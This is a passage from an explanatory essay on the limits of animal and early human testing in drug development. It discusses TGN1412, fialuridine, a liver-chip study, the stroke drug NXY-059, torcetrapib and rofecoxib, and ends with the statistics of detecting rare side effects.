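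This is why a 500-fold safety margin gave no protection. A margin allows for people being more sensitive than monkeys to the same effect, but this effect could not occur in the monkeys at any dose. Testing more monkeys would not have helped either, because larger samples help find rare reactions, and this one harmed all six men who received the drug.

TeGenero's tests of the antibody on human white blood cells did not reveal the danger either. Researchers found only after the trial that these cells release large amounts of cytokines if the antibody is first fixed to a surface, as *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (2007) reports. Human cells are not automatically a better test than monkeys, because the result depends on how the laboratory presents the drug to them.

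The CD28 explanation may also be incomplete. *Living in LALA land* (2024), a review of antibody engineering, notes that activation also required the antibody's stem (its Fc region) to bind a separate set of receptors. It suggests that researchers have underestimated this requirement.

Attarwala reports moderate rises in three cytokines in the monkeys, and reproduces a list of lessons from the trial that includes treating such small effects with more caution. The rises were harder to recognize as a warning before the trial, because the monkeys had no symptoms and a drug meant to stimulate T cells might be expected to raise cytokines a little.

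### Fialuridine

Fialuridine is a nucleoside analogue, a molecule that resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. It was a promising treatment for hepatitis B because it stops the virus from copying itself. Xu, Nishimura and colleagues (2014), in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, list doses at which animals showed no significant abnormalities in their tissues or blood chemistry:

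| Animal | Daily dose | Length of study | Multiple of highest human dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 50 mg/kg | 90 days | 200 |
| Rat | 500 mg/kg | 30 days | 2,000 |
| Dog | 3 mg/kg | 90 days | 12 |
| Monkey | 25 mg/kg | 30 days | 100 |

The last column divides each dose by 0.25 mg/kg, the higher of the two daily doses in the human trial. This exaggerates the margin for small animals, which generally need more of a drug per kilogram to get the same exposure. For a similar antiviral, Xu and colleagues treat about nine times the human dose per kilogram as equivalent in mice. That conversion would cut the mouse margin from 200 to about 22, which would still look comfortable. At 250 mg/kg, four of 50 mice died, but of kidney failure rather than the liver failure seen in the human trial.

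Before the fatal trial, 67 patients had taken fialuridine, none for more than four weeks, according to the trade news service BioWorld. That trial began in March 1993 at the US National Institutes of Health. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), researchers planned six months of treatment, hoping to suppress the virus for longer, and drew most of the 15 patients from an earlier trial.

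For eight weeks, fialuridine had a strong effect on the virus and very few side effects. By week 13, the researchers had stopped the trial because of liver failure, but the damage kept getting worse in patients who were no longer taking the drug. Seven of the 15 patients developed liver failure; five died, and two survived after emergency transplants.

The patients with liver failure had each taken between 551 and 1,753 mg of fialuridine in total. Five patients who had taken 200 mg or less over less than four weeks showed no toxicity. Judging by these patients, a four-week trial could have shown no toxicity however many people took part.

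People disagree about whether anyone should have seen the danger earlier. The Institute of Medicine's panel concluded that the researchers could not have prevented the deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths in Drug Test Called Unavoidable* (1995). Public Citizen, an American consumer group, pointed out that five patients had also died in the earlier trials. But hepatitis B can destroy the liver, so doctors could easily have blamed the virus for a death from liver disease. There is less dispute about the animal data, in which an FDA task force found no suggestion that fialuridine was toxic to the liver or pancreas.

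Fialuridine damages mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy and carry their own DNA. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* explains that the drug blocks the enzyme that copies this DNA. The amount of mitochondrial DNA therefore falls. In liver tissue from the trial, McKenzie, Fried and colleagues (1995) found abnormal mitochondria and a marked build-up of fat. A cell can presumably survive for a while on its existing mitochondria, which would explain why the toxicity was delayed.

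One hypothesis for the difference between species is that human mitochondria have a transporter that lets the drug in and rodent mitochondria do not. A study done after the trial fits this hypothesis. Rats that took 510 mg/kg a day for ten weeks kept normal liver enzymes, although their lactate, a sign of mitochondrial trouble, did rise. The hypothesis fits less well with the results in woodchucks, which are also rodents. Woodchucks with hepatitis lost weight and showed mitochondrial injury from the twelfth week of treatment, according to Attarwala. A longer study in a susceptible species might therefore have detected the toxicity. For a trial of this length, the rules described earlier now call for animal studies that last at least as long.

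### Reproducing the harm in mice with human liver cells

Xu and colleagues tested whether a different kind of mouse could have predicted the liver failure. They used mice with a gene that makes the mouse liver cells vulnerable to a second drug. A short course of that drug killed those cells, and transplanted human cells replaced them. In the mice given the highest fialuridine dose, human cells made up more than 90% of the liver on average.

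Ordinary mice tolerated 400 mg/kg of fialuridine a day for two weeks. All 15 mice with livers containing human cells were lethargic by the third day, and one died, so the researchers stopped on the fourth. Their blood level of an enzyme that leaks from injured liver cells was 11 times that of the ordinary mice. Under the microscope, only the human parts of their livers were damaged. Mice with more human liver cells also tended to have more lactate in their blood (correlation 0.86).

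The harm was also detectable at lower doses, down to 2.5 mg/kg, which is ten times the human dose. At that dose, however, the rise in the liver enzyme was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047) and the tissue looked normal. Sofosbuvir, a related antiviral that does not injure human livers, caused no liver damage in these mice.

This is strong evidence that fialuridine directly poisons human liver cells, but much weaker evidence of how well the mice would work as a routine test, because the researchers tried only one harmful drug and one harmless one and already knew which was which. The mice also have almost no immune system, so testing TGN1412 in them would not have shown its toxicity.

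### Measuring how much animal tests miss

We can't work out from disasters like these how often animal tests miss a toxic drug. That requires the tests' sensitivity, which is the share of harmful drugs or effects they detect. The false pass rate is 100% minus the sensitivity. Filipova and colleagues cite an analysis in which animal tests identified only 19% of serious human adverse effects, which would mean a false pass rate of 81%.

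Defenders of animal tests can fairly reply that figures like this come from human data, which leave out the molecules the tests stopped.

Suppose 200 drug candidates would seriously harm people, and animal tests reveal the harm in 150 of them. Developers drop 140 of those but go ahead with ten, because the disease is grave or because the harmful dose seems far above the dose planned for people. They also go ahead with the 50 that the tests missed. Someone who later studies the 60 harmful drugs that reached people will find that animal tests had flagged ten of them, or 17%, although the tests' true sensitivity was 75%.

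So the 19% could be consistent with either quite good animal tests or bad ones. Morton Swartz, who chaired the fialuridine panel, said that serious harm in clinical trials is rare. That may be because animal tests remove most dangerous molecules, or because few molecules are dangerous at the low doses that volunteers receive. Trial records alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

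### The liver chip

Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022) took a different approach in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*. They checked whether a new test would have caught liver damage from drugs that had passed animal tests.

The chip is a small piece of clear, flexible polymer with two channels separated by a porous membrane. One channel holds human hepatocytes, the main working cells of the liver, and the other holds three supporting types of liver cell. Fluid carrying the drug flows past them for a week. The researchers measured how much albumin (a blood protein) the cells made, how much of a liver enzyme leaked out, and how damaged the cells looked. They tested 27 drugs on 870 chips, and the people running the tests and analysing the results did not know which drug was which.

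They tested 18 of the drugs on cells from two donors. The chip flagged 13 of the 15 toxic drugs, a sensitivity of 87%, and none of the three harmless ones. It flagged fialuridine, which halved albumin production at concentrations below the peak level in patients' blood, while a harmless relative of the drug had no effect at 300 times the peak level.

This is an impressive result, but several features of the study flatter the chip:

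- With only 15 toxic drugs, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 61.5% to 96.0%.
- The researchers chose the cut-off between toxic and harmless after seeing the data, to catch as many toxic drugs as possible without a false alarm. With a cut-off and method from an earlier study, the chip caught 12 of the 15, or 80%.
- Three harmless drugs are far too few to measure false alarms. A chip that wrongly flagged a third of all harmless drugs would still clear all three about 30% of the time.
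- Clusters of human liver cells called spheroids, an existing test, caught only 47% of the toxic drugs even with a cut-off chosen in the same way. But the researchers had added eight of the drugs knowing that spheroids predict their toxicity poorly, so the comparison is hardly fair.

Many of the authors work for Emulate, which sells the chip.

The chip flags 87% of toxic drugs, but Ewart and colleagues also write that a toxic signal in the chip would mean a roughly 87% probability of toxicity in humans. That probability is the share of flagged drugs that are toxic, which depends on how many candidates are toxic and how often the chip flags harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidates were toxic to the liver and the chip wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, it would flag 87 toxic candidates and 90 harmless ones, so the probability would be 49%.

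All the toxic drugs in the study had gone through animal tests before being given to people. The 87% therefore estimates the share of liver-toxic drugs the chip would catch among those that pass animal tests, which is what a developer needs to know when adding the chip to existing tests. The overall gain would be modest because, by the study's figures, liver injury accounts for only 13% of trial failures due to safety. A chip with 87% sensitivity would prevent about 11% of safety failures.

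### Why a clean animal result usually precedes a clean trial

Another way to judge animal tests is to measure what share of the drugs that show no toxicity in animals also show none in their first human trial. This share can be very high even if the tests catch few dangerous drugs.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates would cause visible harm in their first human trial. A poor animal test detects ten of them, a sensitivity of 20%, and never flags a harmless candidate. Of the 990 candidates that pass the animal test, 950 have a clean human trial, which is 96%. Without the animal test, the figure would have been 95%. The 96% is high almost entirely because most candidates were harmless to begin with.

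The first human trial is also a weak standard for judging animal tests. Because it is small and short, it usually misses rare or slow harms too, so a count of this kind will record drugs with those harms as correctly cleared. If the early four-week trials of fialuridine were recorded as clean, the drug would count as a success for animal testing. TGN1412 would count as a failure because its harm was immediate and affected everyone who took it.

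### Regulators' moves away from animal tests

The TGN1412 disaster led to expert recommendations that changed how researchers run first-in-human trials. After the fialuridine disaster, woodchucks became the usual animal for testing whether nucleoside analogues for hepatitis B damage mitochondria, according to Attarwala.

Regulators have recently begun to accept evidence from tests other than animal tests. Filipova and colleagues cite the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 in the United States and a European Commission roadmap for phasing out animal tests in chemical safety assessment. In September 2026, the FDA also changed its wording from "animal tests" to "nonclinical tests".

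This is sensible for a drug like TGN1412. If the cells that cause the harm respond differently in monkeys, a well-designed test on human cells is more useful than another monkey study. But the new tests have gaps too. An industry consortium had recommended the drug pemoline for testing liver models, but Ewart and colleagues left it out because it harms the liver through an immune reaction, which their chip would probably have needed extra immune cells to show.

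Replacing animal tests with a new test is also riskier than using both. A developer who drops the animal study needs to know that the new test will catch the toxic molecules animal tests would have caught, as well as those they would have missed. The liver-chip study can't show that the chip would catch the first group, because every toxic drug in the study had already passed animal tests.

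## NXY-059: a stroke drug that worked in animals and failed in patients

Developers also use animals to judge whether a drug works, and these tests have an especially poor record in stroke research. In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and the tissue that artery supplies dies over the following hours, forming an infarct. A neuroprotectant is a drug meant to keep that tissue alive. Laboratories have found many that shrink the infarct in animals, but by the start of 2026 none had succeeded in human trials and clinical practice, according to *Feasibility of a Multi-Laboratory Model of Middle Cerebral Artery Thromboembolic Stroke*.

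NXY-059 was supposed to be different. Researchers had already written rules to keep weak stroke drugs out of trials, and NXY-059 satisfied them.

### The STAIR criteria and the animal evidence

The Stroke Therapy Academic Industry Roundtable (STAIR) published the rules as recommendations in 1999. *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia*, a later meta-analysis, reduces them to nine criteria. A drug should improve both movement and cognition, and the benefit should last at least a month. It should work in two laboratories, in both sexes, in primates, and whether the blocked artery reopens or stays shut. Researchers should give it by a route practical in patients, and should randomise and blind their experiments.

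NXY-059 traps free radicals, reactive molecules that damage brain tissue during a stroke. Eleven publications on mice, rats, rabbits and marmosets together met all nine criteria. Nine of them reported infarct size, in a total of 408 animals, and the drug reduced it by an average of 43.3% (95% confidence interval 34.7% to 52.8%).

*1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke* (O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues, 2006) scored treatments from 0 to 10 for how widely researchers had tested them in animals. NXY-059 scored 10, as did only three other treatments that doctors had given to stroke patients. But the score didn't account for whether the experiments were randomised or blinded.

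### SAINT I and SAINT II

*NXY-059 for the Treatment of Acute Stroke* (Diener, Lees and colleagues, 2008) reports that AstraZeneca, the drug's developer, moved NXY-059 from Phase II to Phase III based on long-term behavioural results in marmosets. The Phase III trials were, in effect, the first serious test of whether the drug helped people.

In both trials, patients started a 72-hour infusion of NXY-059 or a placebo, chosen at random, within six hours of their first symptoms. After 90 days, researchers rated their disability on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 5 (bedridden and needing constant care). They scored patients who died as 5.

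| | Patients randomised | Patients analysed | Odds ratio for less disability | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAINT I | 1,722 | 1,699 | 1.20 | 1.01–1.42 | 0.038 |
| SAINT II | 3,306 | 3,195 | 0.94 | 0.83–1.06 | 0.33 |
| Both trials | 5,028 | 4,894 | 1.02 | 0.92–1.13 | 0.68 |

An odds ratio of 1.20 means that the odds of ending up in a better category were 20% higher with the drug. SAINT I was therefore a marginal success. HCPLive reported that the drug had no effect on the trial's other main endpoint, a score of neurological damage. An unplanned analysis suggested that it reduced brain haemorrhages in patients who had taken the clot-dissolving drug alteplase.

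*NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007) reports that SAINT II, which was nearly twice as large as SAINT I, found no benefit on disability, haemorrhages or any secondary endpoint. In the two trials together, 16.7% of patients on the drug died, compared with 16.5% on placebo. Too low a dose is unlikely to explain the failure, because 96% of the treated patients whose blood levels of the drug were measured had levels well above those that protected animals.

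Diener and colleagues concluded that the SAINT I result was probably due to chance. They suspected that the patients who got the drug had a better outlook to begin with, but couldn't identify which characteristic was responsible.

A false positive like this shouldn't be very surprising in a field with so few working drugs. Suppose 100 stroke drugs reach Phase III and only five of them work. Assume a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of a false positive for one that doesn't, which is the figure Prasad and Makary give for a single trial. On average, four of the five working drugs and about 2.4 of the other 95 would have positive trials, so more than a third of the positive results would be wrong.

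After SAINT I, NXY-059 had one positive trial, a plausible mechanism and extensive animal data, which is roughly what the FDA requires under its new single-trial default. Reviewers might well have refused the drug anyway because the trial result was so marginal, but the animal data would have wrongly encouraged them to approve it.

### What was wrong with the animal studies

After SAINT II, researchers went back to the animal studies. The meta-analysis of the nine infarct publications compared those that reported particular safeguards with those that did not:

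| Feature of the study | Reduction in infarct with the feature | Reduction without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to drug or control | 20.3% | 52.8% |
| Assignment concealed from the time of the stroke until the assessment | 25.1% | 54.0% |
| Rats with high blood pressure instead of healthy animals | 17.6% | 47.8% |

Concealing which rats will get the drug matters because a surgeon causes the stroke, often by threading a filament into an artery, and some operations do more damage than others. A surgeon who knows may unintentionally operate slightly more gently on a rat that will be treated. Researchers who know may also be quicker to discard a treated rat that does badly, blaming a faulty operation.

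Without random assignment, the treated animals may be healthier to begin with. In a survey, several stroke researchers counted their animals as randomised because they were "chosen at random from the cage". This is not random assignment, because the first rat someone catches may well be the slowest or the sickest.

Only three of the nine publications reported random assignment, and only two of those also reported concealment and blinded assessment of the outcome. With so few publications, the comparisons are fragile. Unexpectedly, two studies that did not name their anaesthetic found almost no benefit (4.3%), although leaving out such a detail is usually a sign of a worse study. Blinded assessment made no significant difference.

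*Empirical Evidence of Bias in the Design of Experimental Stroke Studies* looked for the same patterns across stroke treatments. Studies exaggerated the benefit if the surgeon knew which animals were assigned to treatment or if the animals were otherwise healthy, but random assignment had no significant effect on the reported benefit.

NXY-059 still appeared effective in animals when unpublished studies were included. In *Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke*, Bath, Gray and colleagues used data from AstraZeneca and the researchers who had run the experiments to assemble 15 studies, four of them unpublished, with 585 animals in 12 laboratories. They found signs of several kinds of bias, including publication bias, but the drug still reduced both infarct size and motor impairment.

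Bias therefore probably explains only part of the gap between animals and patients. Even the better-designed studies found that NXY-059 shrank the infarct by about a fifth, so it may really have protected rats. (To detect an effect of 20% instead of 43%, a laboratory needs about four and a half times as many animals, and the typical group had about eight.)

Several differences could explain why a real effect in rats didn't help patients:

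- About 77% of SAINT II patients had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 7% of the animals.
- Animals typically got the drug 145 minutes after the stroke, whereas patients waited an average of 228 minutes in SAINT II. In one set of rabbit experiments, treatment no longer helped if it started after three hours.
- Most animal studies measured the infarct, while the trials measured disability.

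The trials only partly support the idea that NXY-059 failed because patients were treated too late. Patients who started treatment within four hours did no better on the drug than those who started later. However, only about 22% of patients started within three hours, so a benefit limited to very early treatment would have been hard to detect.

### Why more positive studies added so little

Many studies in many laboratories had tested NXY-059 in animals, yet they were a poor guide to how it would work in patients. Most of them used healthy animals, a weakness that repeating the studies could not correct.

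Suppose that, before any testing, a stroke drug has a 10% chance of working in patients, a 30% chance of working only in young, healthy animals, and a 60% chance of doing nothing. A study in young, healthy animals is positive 90% of the time if the drug works in them, and 10% of the time if it does nothing.

One positive study raises the chance that the drug works in patients from 10% to 21%. Nine positive studies raise it to 25%, and further studies cannot raise it higher. By then the researchers can be sure that the drug has an effect, but a drug that works only in healthy animals would have produced the same results as one that works in patients.

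A different kind of study would be far more useful. Suppose the tenth study uses old animals with high blood pressure, and that a drug that works in patients has a 90% chance of passing it, while a drug that works only in healthy animals has a 10% chance. A positive result would then raise the chance that the drug works in patients from 25% to 75%.

The STAIR criteria did include variety, but researchers applied them to the whole collection of studies, so one paper could supply the primates and another the blinding. Only one publication on NXY-059 reported meeting all the criteria for study quality. The meta-analysis recommends that every study include the safeguards against bias, and that researchers systematically review all the animal data before starting a trial. Diener and colleagues were more pessimistic, suggesting that data from rats and small primates perhaps cannot be transferred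 to human stroke at all.

### How often animal results carry over to patients

NXY-059 was an unusually well-supported stroke drug. O'Collins and colleagues found 1,026 treatments tested or used for stroke, of which 114 had reached patients. Those 114 had reduced damage in animals by 31.3% on average, compared with 24.4% for treatments tested only in animals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Companies and doctors had apparently not been choosing the treatments that did best in animals.

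For 51% of the 114 stroke treatments used in patients, the first report of that use came before the first report of a test in the main type of animal stroke model. These treatments can't all count as false passes, because the animal test often hadn't been done yet.

Choosing the drugs with the best animal results might not have worked either. Alteplase, then the only approved drug for acute stroke, reduced damage in animals by an average of 4%. That average seems to include a hamster study in which damage rose by 1,250%, and without it the figure would be nearer 19%. Even 19% is less than half the average for NXY-059, so ranking the two drugs by their animal results would have put NXY-059, which failed in patients, above alteplase.

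Drugs for other acute injuries have a similar record. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,257 rodent studies from 1990 to 2010, mostly of injuries such as spinal cord, lung and brain trauma. Of the 83 drugs that had gone on to human trials and had enough data to classify, only three (3.6%) met the paper's strict definition of success, which required approval of a new kind of drug for the same condition tested in rodents. One of the three was growth hormone for burns. Doctors now avoid giving it to critically ill adults because 44% of those who took it in a trial died, compared with 18% of the others.

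The 3.6% success rate covers only the 83 drugs that had reached human trials, not all drugs tested in animals. Of the other 80 drugs, Entwistle and colleagues classified only 15 as definite failures, including progesterone, which looked good in rodents with brain injuries and then failed in two large trials. Regulators had approved another 29 for some other condition. Many of these were existing medicines such as statins, and a company may have little reason to seek approval for a new use of an old drug. Counting only the three successes and the 15 definite failures gives a success rate of 17%, which is probably too high, since some of the other drugs also had discouraging trials.

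Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, covered a much wider range of diseases. Among 281 therapies whose first animal study was at least ten years old, 50% had reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. Yet they also reported "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and in people, which seems to conflict with the low approval rate.

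Ineichen and colleagues took 62 therapies with at least five animal studies each and divided the share of positive results in clinical studies by the share in animal studies. The ratio averaged 0.86, which doesn't mean that 86% of the therapies that work in animals also work in people. A ratio like this can be high even if animal results give no information about which drugs work. Suppose that, for every drug, good or bad, 80% of animal studies and 69% of clinical studies come out positive. The ratio is again 0.86, but the animal results are the same for drugs that work and drugs that don't.

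The clinical tests were also fairly easy to pass, because many early clinical studies are small and have no control group. Across the 62 therapies, 79% of animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that animal studies and early clinical studies agree partly because both are poorly designed. The researchers also relied on each study's own conclusion about whether the treatment worked, which may be too favourable.

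Approval is much harder to achieve because it requires larger trials and usually a company willing to pay for them. Half of the 281 therapies were never tested in people. About 10% of the rest won approval, which is within the range of the industry estimates discussed earlier. For circulatory diseases, including stroke, the concordance was 0.88, but only 1% of 166 therapies won approval.

Ineichen and colleagues calculated the 5% from therapies that researchers had tested in animals, whether or not the animal tests succeeded. *The 5% Problem*, a survey of how researchers responded to the figure, wrongly describes it as the share of therapies succeeding in animals that later win approval. For 31% of the therapies that reached people, the first human study came before the first animal study, so the 5% can't be converted into a false pass rate for animal tests.

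### SPAN: running animal studies like clinical trials

After NXY-059 failed, Bath, Macleod and Green proposed in *Emulating multicentre clinical stroke trials* that animal studies should copy the design of human trials as far as possible. The US National Institutes of Health later funded the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN), which attempted to do this.

Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues (2026) describe how the network worked in *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions*. Six laboratories ran the experiments, and a separate centre assigned the treatments at random and packed the drugs in identical vials so that surgeons could not tell them apart. Other researchers scored videos of the animals' behaviour without knowing which treatment each had received. The network also accounted for every animal, which made it harder for a laboratory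 to quietly drop the ones that did badly.

The network tested six treatments in 2,615 rodents. According to *Evolving Clinical–Translational Investigations of Cerebroprotection in Ischemic Stroke*, these were the drugs fasudil, fingolimod, tocilizumab and veliparib, the antioxidant uric acid, and remote ischaemic conditioning, which briefly restricts blood flow to a limb. The main endpoint was performance on the corner test about 30 days after the stroke. An animal with damage on one side of the brain tends to turn the same way each time it leaves a corner.

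The first stage used healthy young mice, and the researchers kept all six treatments after it. They then added old mice, obese mice and rats with high blood pressure, and dropped three treatments after the second stage and two more after the third. This pattern would be expected if healthy young animals are too easy a test, but the researchers also had more data when they made the later decisions.

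Uric acid was the only candidate not eliminated. It improved results on the corner test but showed no benefit on the secondary endpoints, so the SPAN investigators recommended more animal studies before any human trial (Medical Xpress, 2023).

An earlier trial, URICO-ICTUS, gave stroke patients uric acid alongside alteplase and found no overall benefit. In an analysis done afterwards, uric acid seemed to help 45 patients who had also had a thrombectomy, a procedure that pulls the clot out of the artery, according to *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*. In SPAN, the surgeon blocks the artery with a filament and then removes it, which resembles a thrombectomy, so SPAN's result gives some support to that finding. But stroke researchers have good reason to be wary, because *Key design elements of successful acute ischemic stroke treatment trials* noted in 2023 that no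 later stroke trial had ever confirmed a positive result from a subgroup or a secondary endpoint.

FreeOx Biotech, which grew out of the Hospital Clínic de Barcelona, holds a US patent on combining uric acid with thrombectomy and has announced a pivotal trial. As of March 2025, a follow-up trial in the United States had been planned but not started. *Uric Acid in Cerebral Ischemia*, an October 2025 review of the human evidence, still called for larger studies.

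SPAN was harder to pass than the studies that supported NXY-059, but it isn't yet clear that it predicts results in patients any better. Its laboratories all used rodents and the same operation, so the same weakness may affect all their results. A successful trial of uric acid would be encouraging, but one result is too few to estimate how often SPAN would pass an ineffective drug.

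## Torcetrapib and rofecoxib: harms found only in late or long trials

NXY-059 did not help stroke patients, but the two SAINT trials showed little sign that it harmed them. Torcetrapib, a heart drug from Pfizer, did show harm in Phase III, where patients who took it died more often than patients who did not. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, passed both Phase III and regulatory review. It had been on sale for five years when a trial meant to study bowel polyps found that it nearly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other clot-related events.

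### The case for raising HDL

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles that include low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). People with a lot of LDL cholesterol tend to have more heart attacks, and people with a lot of HDL cholesterol tend to have fewer. Statins already lowered LDL cholesterol, so raising HDL cholesterol looked like a good next step. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, so it should raise HDL cholesterol and lower LDL cholesterol.

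Human genetics and animal studies gave good reason to target CETP. *Obicetrapib*, a review of CETP-blocking drugs, traces the idea to the 1990 discovery that people with an inherited CETP deficiency have very high HDL, which was associated with less coronary disease. Arterial disease developed more slowly in animals without the CETP gene and faster in animals given it.

In early trials, torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 60–100% and lowered LDL cholesterol by up to 20%, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*. FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials had Divergent Results* (2017) reports that Phase II also showed small increases in blood pressure in some patients. Going ahead was reasonable on the theory of the time that raising HDL protects the heart. Anyone who accepted that theory would have expected the large increase in HDL to outweigh the harm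 from slightly higher blood pressure.

Pfizer's Phase III trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people with heart disease, diabetes or a similar cardiovascular risk. All of them took the statin atorvastatin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, so the surrogate endpoints looked as good as they had in Phase II. But major cardiovascular events were 25% more common in the torcetrapib group (95% confidence interval 9% to 44%), and deaths were 58% more common (14% to 119%). Pfizer stopped the trial on 2 December 2006, when the median patient had been in it for 550 days.

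The absolute increases were 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths, according to *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*. The increase in deaths was 58% in relative terms, which implies that about 0.7% of patients died without torcetrapib and 1.1% died with it. Even if it had lasted as long as ILLUMINATE, a Phase II trial with 250 patients in each group would have had, on average, about two deaths without torcetrapib and three with it, a difference too small to support any conclusion.

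### The two flaws in torcetrapib

Torcetrapib had an off-target effect, meaning it did something besides block CETP. In ILLUMINATE, it raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP to block, as *High-Density Lipoprotein* points out.

The rise in blood pressure may not have caused the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. The risk of death was higher, however, among patients on torcetrapib whose potassium fell more than the median, which would fit harm from aldosterone. Both comparisons group patients by how they responded to the drug, so they are less reliable than the randomised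 comparison, and the exact cause of the deaths remains unknown.

The other flaw was in the surrogate endpoint. People with high HDL may have healthier hearts for another reason, such as exercising more. If so, a drug that raises HDL would change the measurement without making patients' hearts healthier.

*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that the off-target effect can't explain the whole failure. If higher HDL should have cut the risk by 75% and lower LDL by another 25%, the off-target effect would have had to cancel both reductions and then add the 25% increase seen in the trial. The review adds these percentages, but the remaining risks should be multiplied, which gives an expected risk of 0.25 × 0.75, or 19% of normal. The off-target effect would have had to multiply that by nearly seven to reach 125%. That is very implausible, but so is a 75% benefit from HDL. If the HDL benefit were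 20%, the off-target effect would only have had to double the risk, which ILLUMINATE alone could not rule out.

Later CETP blockers provide a better test, because they raised HDL without torcetrapib's off-target effects:

- Dalcetrapib raised HDL by 31–40% without changing LDL, and had no benefit on cardiovascular outcomes, according to *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies*. It did not raise blood pressure.
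- Evacetrapib improved patients' cholesterol levels, but after a median of 26 months, 12.9% of patients on the drug had had a cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8% on placebo, as Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues found in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*.
- Anacetrapib raised HDL by 138% and lowered LDL by 40% in an early trial. In the much larger REVEAL trial, it reduced major coronary events by about 9% over four years. That is a real benefit, but a small one for such a large change in HDL, and the fall in LDL could account for it.

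Niacin, which raises HDL in a different way from torcetrapib, also failed to reduce cardiovascular disease when added to statins in two large trials, according to *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction*.

If torcetrapib without its off-target effect would have performed like evacetrapib, then the off-target effect explains nearly all the harm, and the flawed surrogate endpoint explains why no benefit offset it. The off-target effect mattered more for the patients in ILLUMINATE. A company deciding whether to develop the drug would have had more reason to worry about the surrogate, because removing the off-target effect would still have left a drug that did little or nothing.

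A surrogate closer to the disease might have given a better warning. In the RADIANCE 1 trial, researchers used ultrasound to measure neck artery walls in 900 patients with inherited high cholesterol. Torcetrapib raised HDL by 52% but did not slow the thickening of the walls, and a secondary measurement suggested that it made one artery worse, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*. However, the scans were spread over 24 months, so this check would have been slow.

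### Rofecoxib's approval

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and can cause bleeding stomach ulcers. Rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2, which the stomach lining does not normally produce. Merck hoped it would relieve pain as well as the older drugs and cause fewer ulcers.

When the FDA approved rofecoxib (Vioxx) in May 1999, about 5,000 patients had taken it, and the data did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke, according to Senate testimony by Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official. But *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*, in The Pink Sheet, reported that the agency's medical reviewers had found it hard to draw meaningful conclusions from so few events. One reviewer noted that clot-related events were more frequent on Vioxx than on placebo and wrote that settling the question would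 take a large database, according to other Senate testimony quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2004).

### How many patients it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000. The harm is easiest to detect if it almost never occurs without the drug, as with an unusual kind of liver failure, because even one case may make doctors suspicious.

If the harm affects a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this has to be 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so *np* has to be about 3:

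*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

For a harm affecting one in 1,000, that means 3,000 patients taking the drug. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that if *n* patients take a drug and none has the harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*.

Most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). If half of 1,000 patients take the drug and none has a given side effect, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the side effect's true rate at 3 ÷ 500, or about one patient in 167. If companies respond to the FDA's new single-trial default by enrolling fewer patients in total, this limit will rise.

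One case is often not enough to convince anybody. Seeing at least three cases with 95% probability takes about 6,300 patients. The numbers are far larger when the harm is something that also happens without the drug, because researchers then have to show that it happens more often in one group than in another. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs roughly

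*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the rate without the drug and *p*₂ the rate with it. In every row below, the drug harms one extra patient in 1,000:

| Rate without the drug | Rate with the drug | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.1% | 3,000 on the drug, to see one case |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 in each group |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 in each group |

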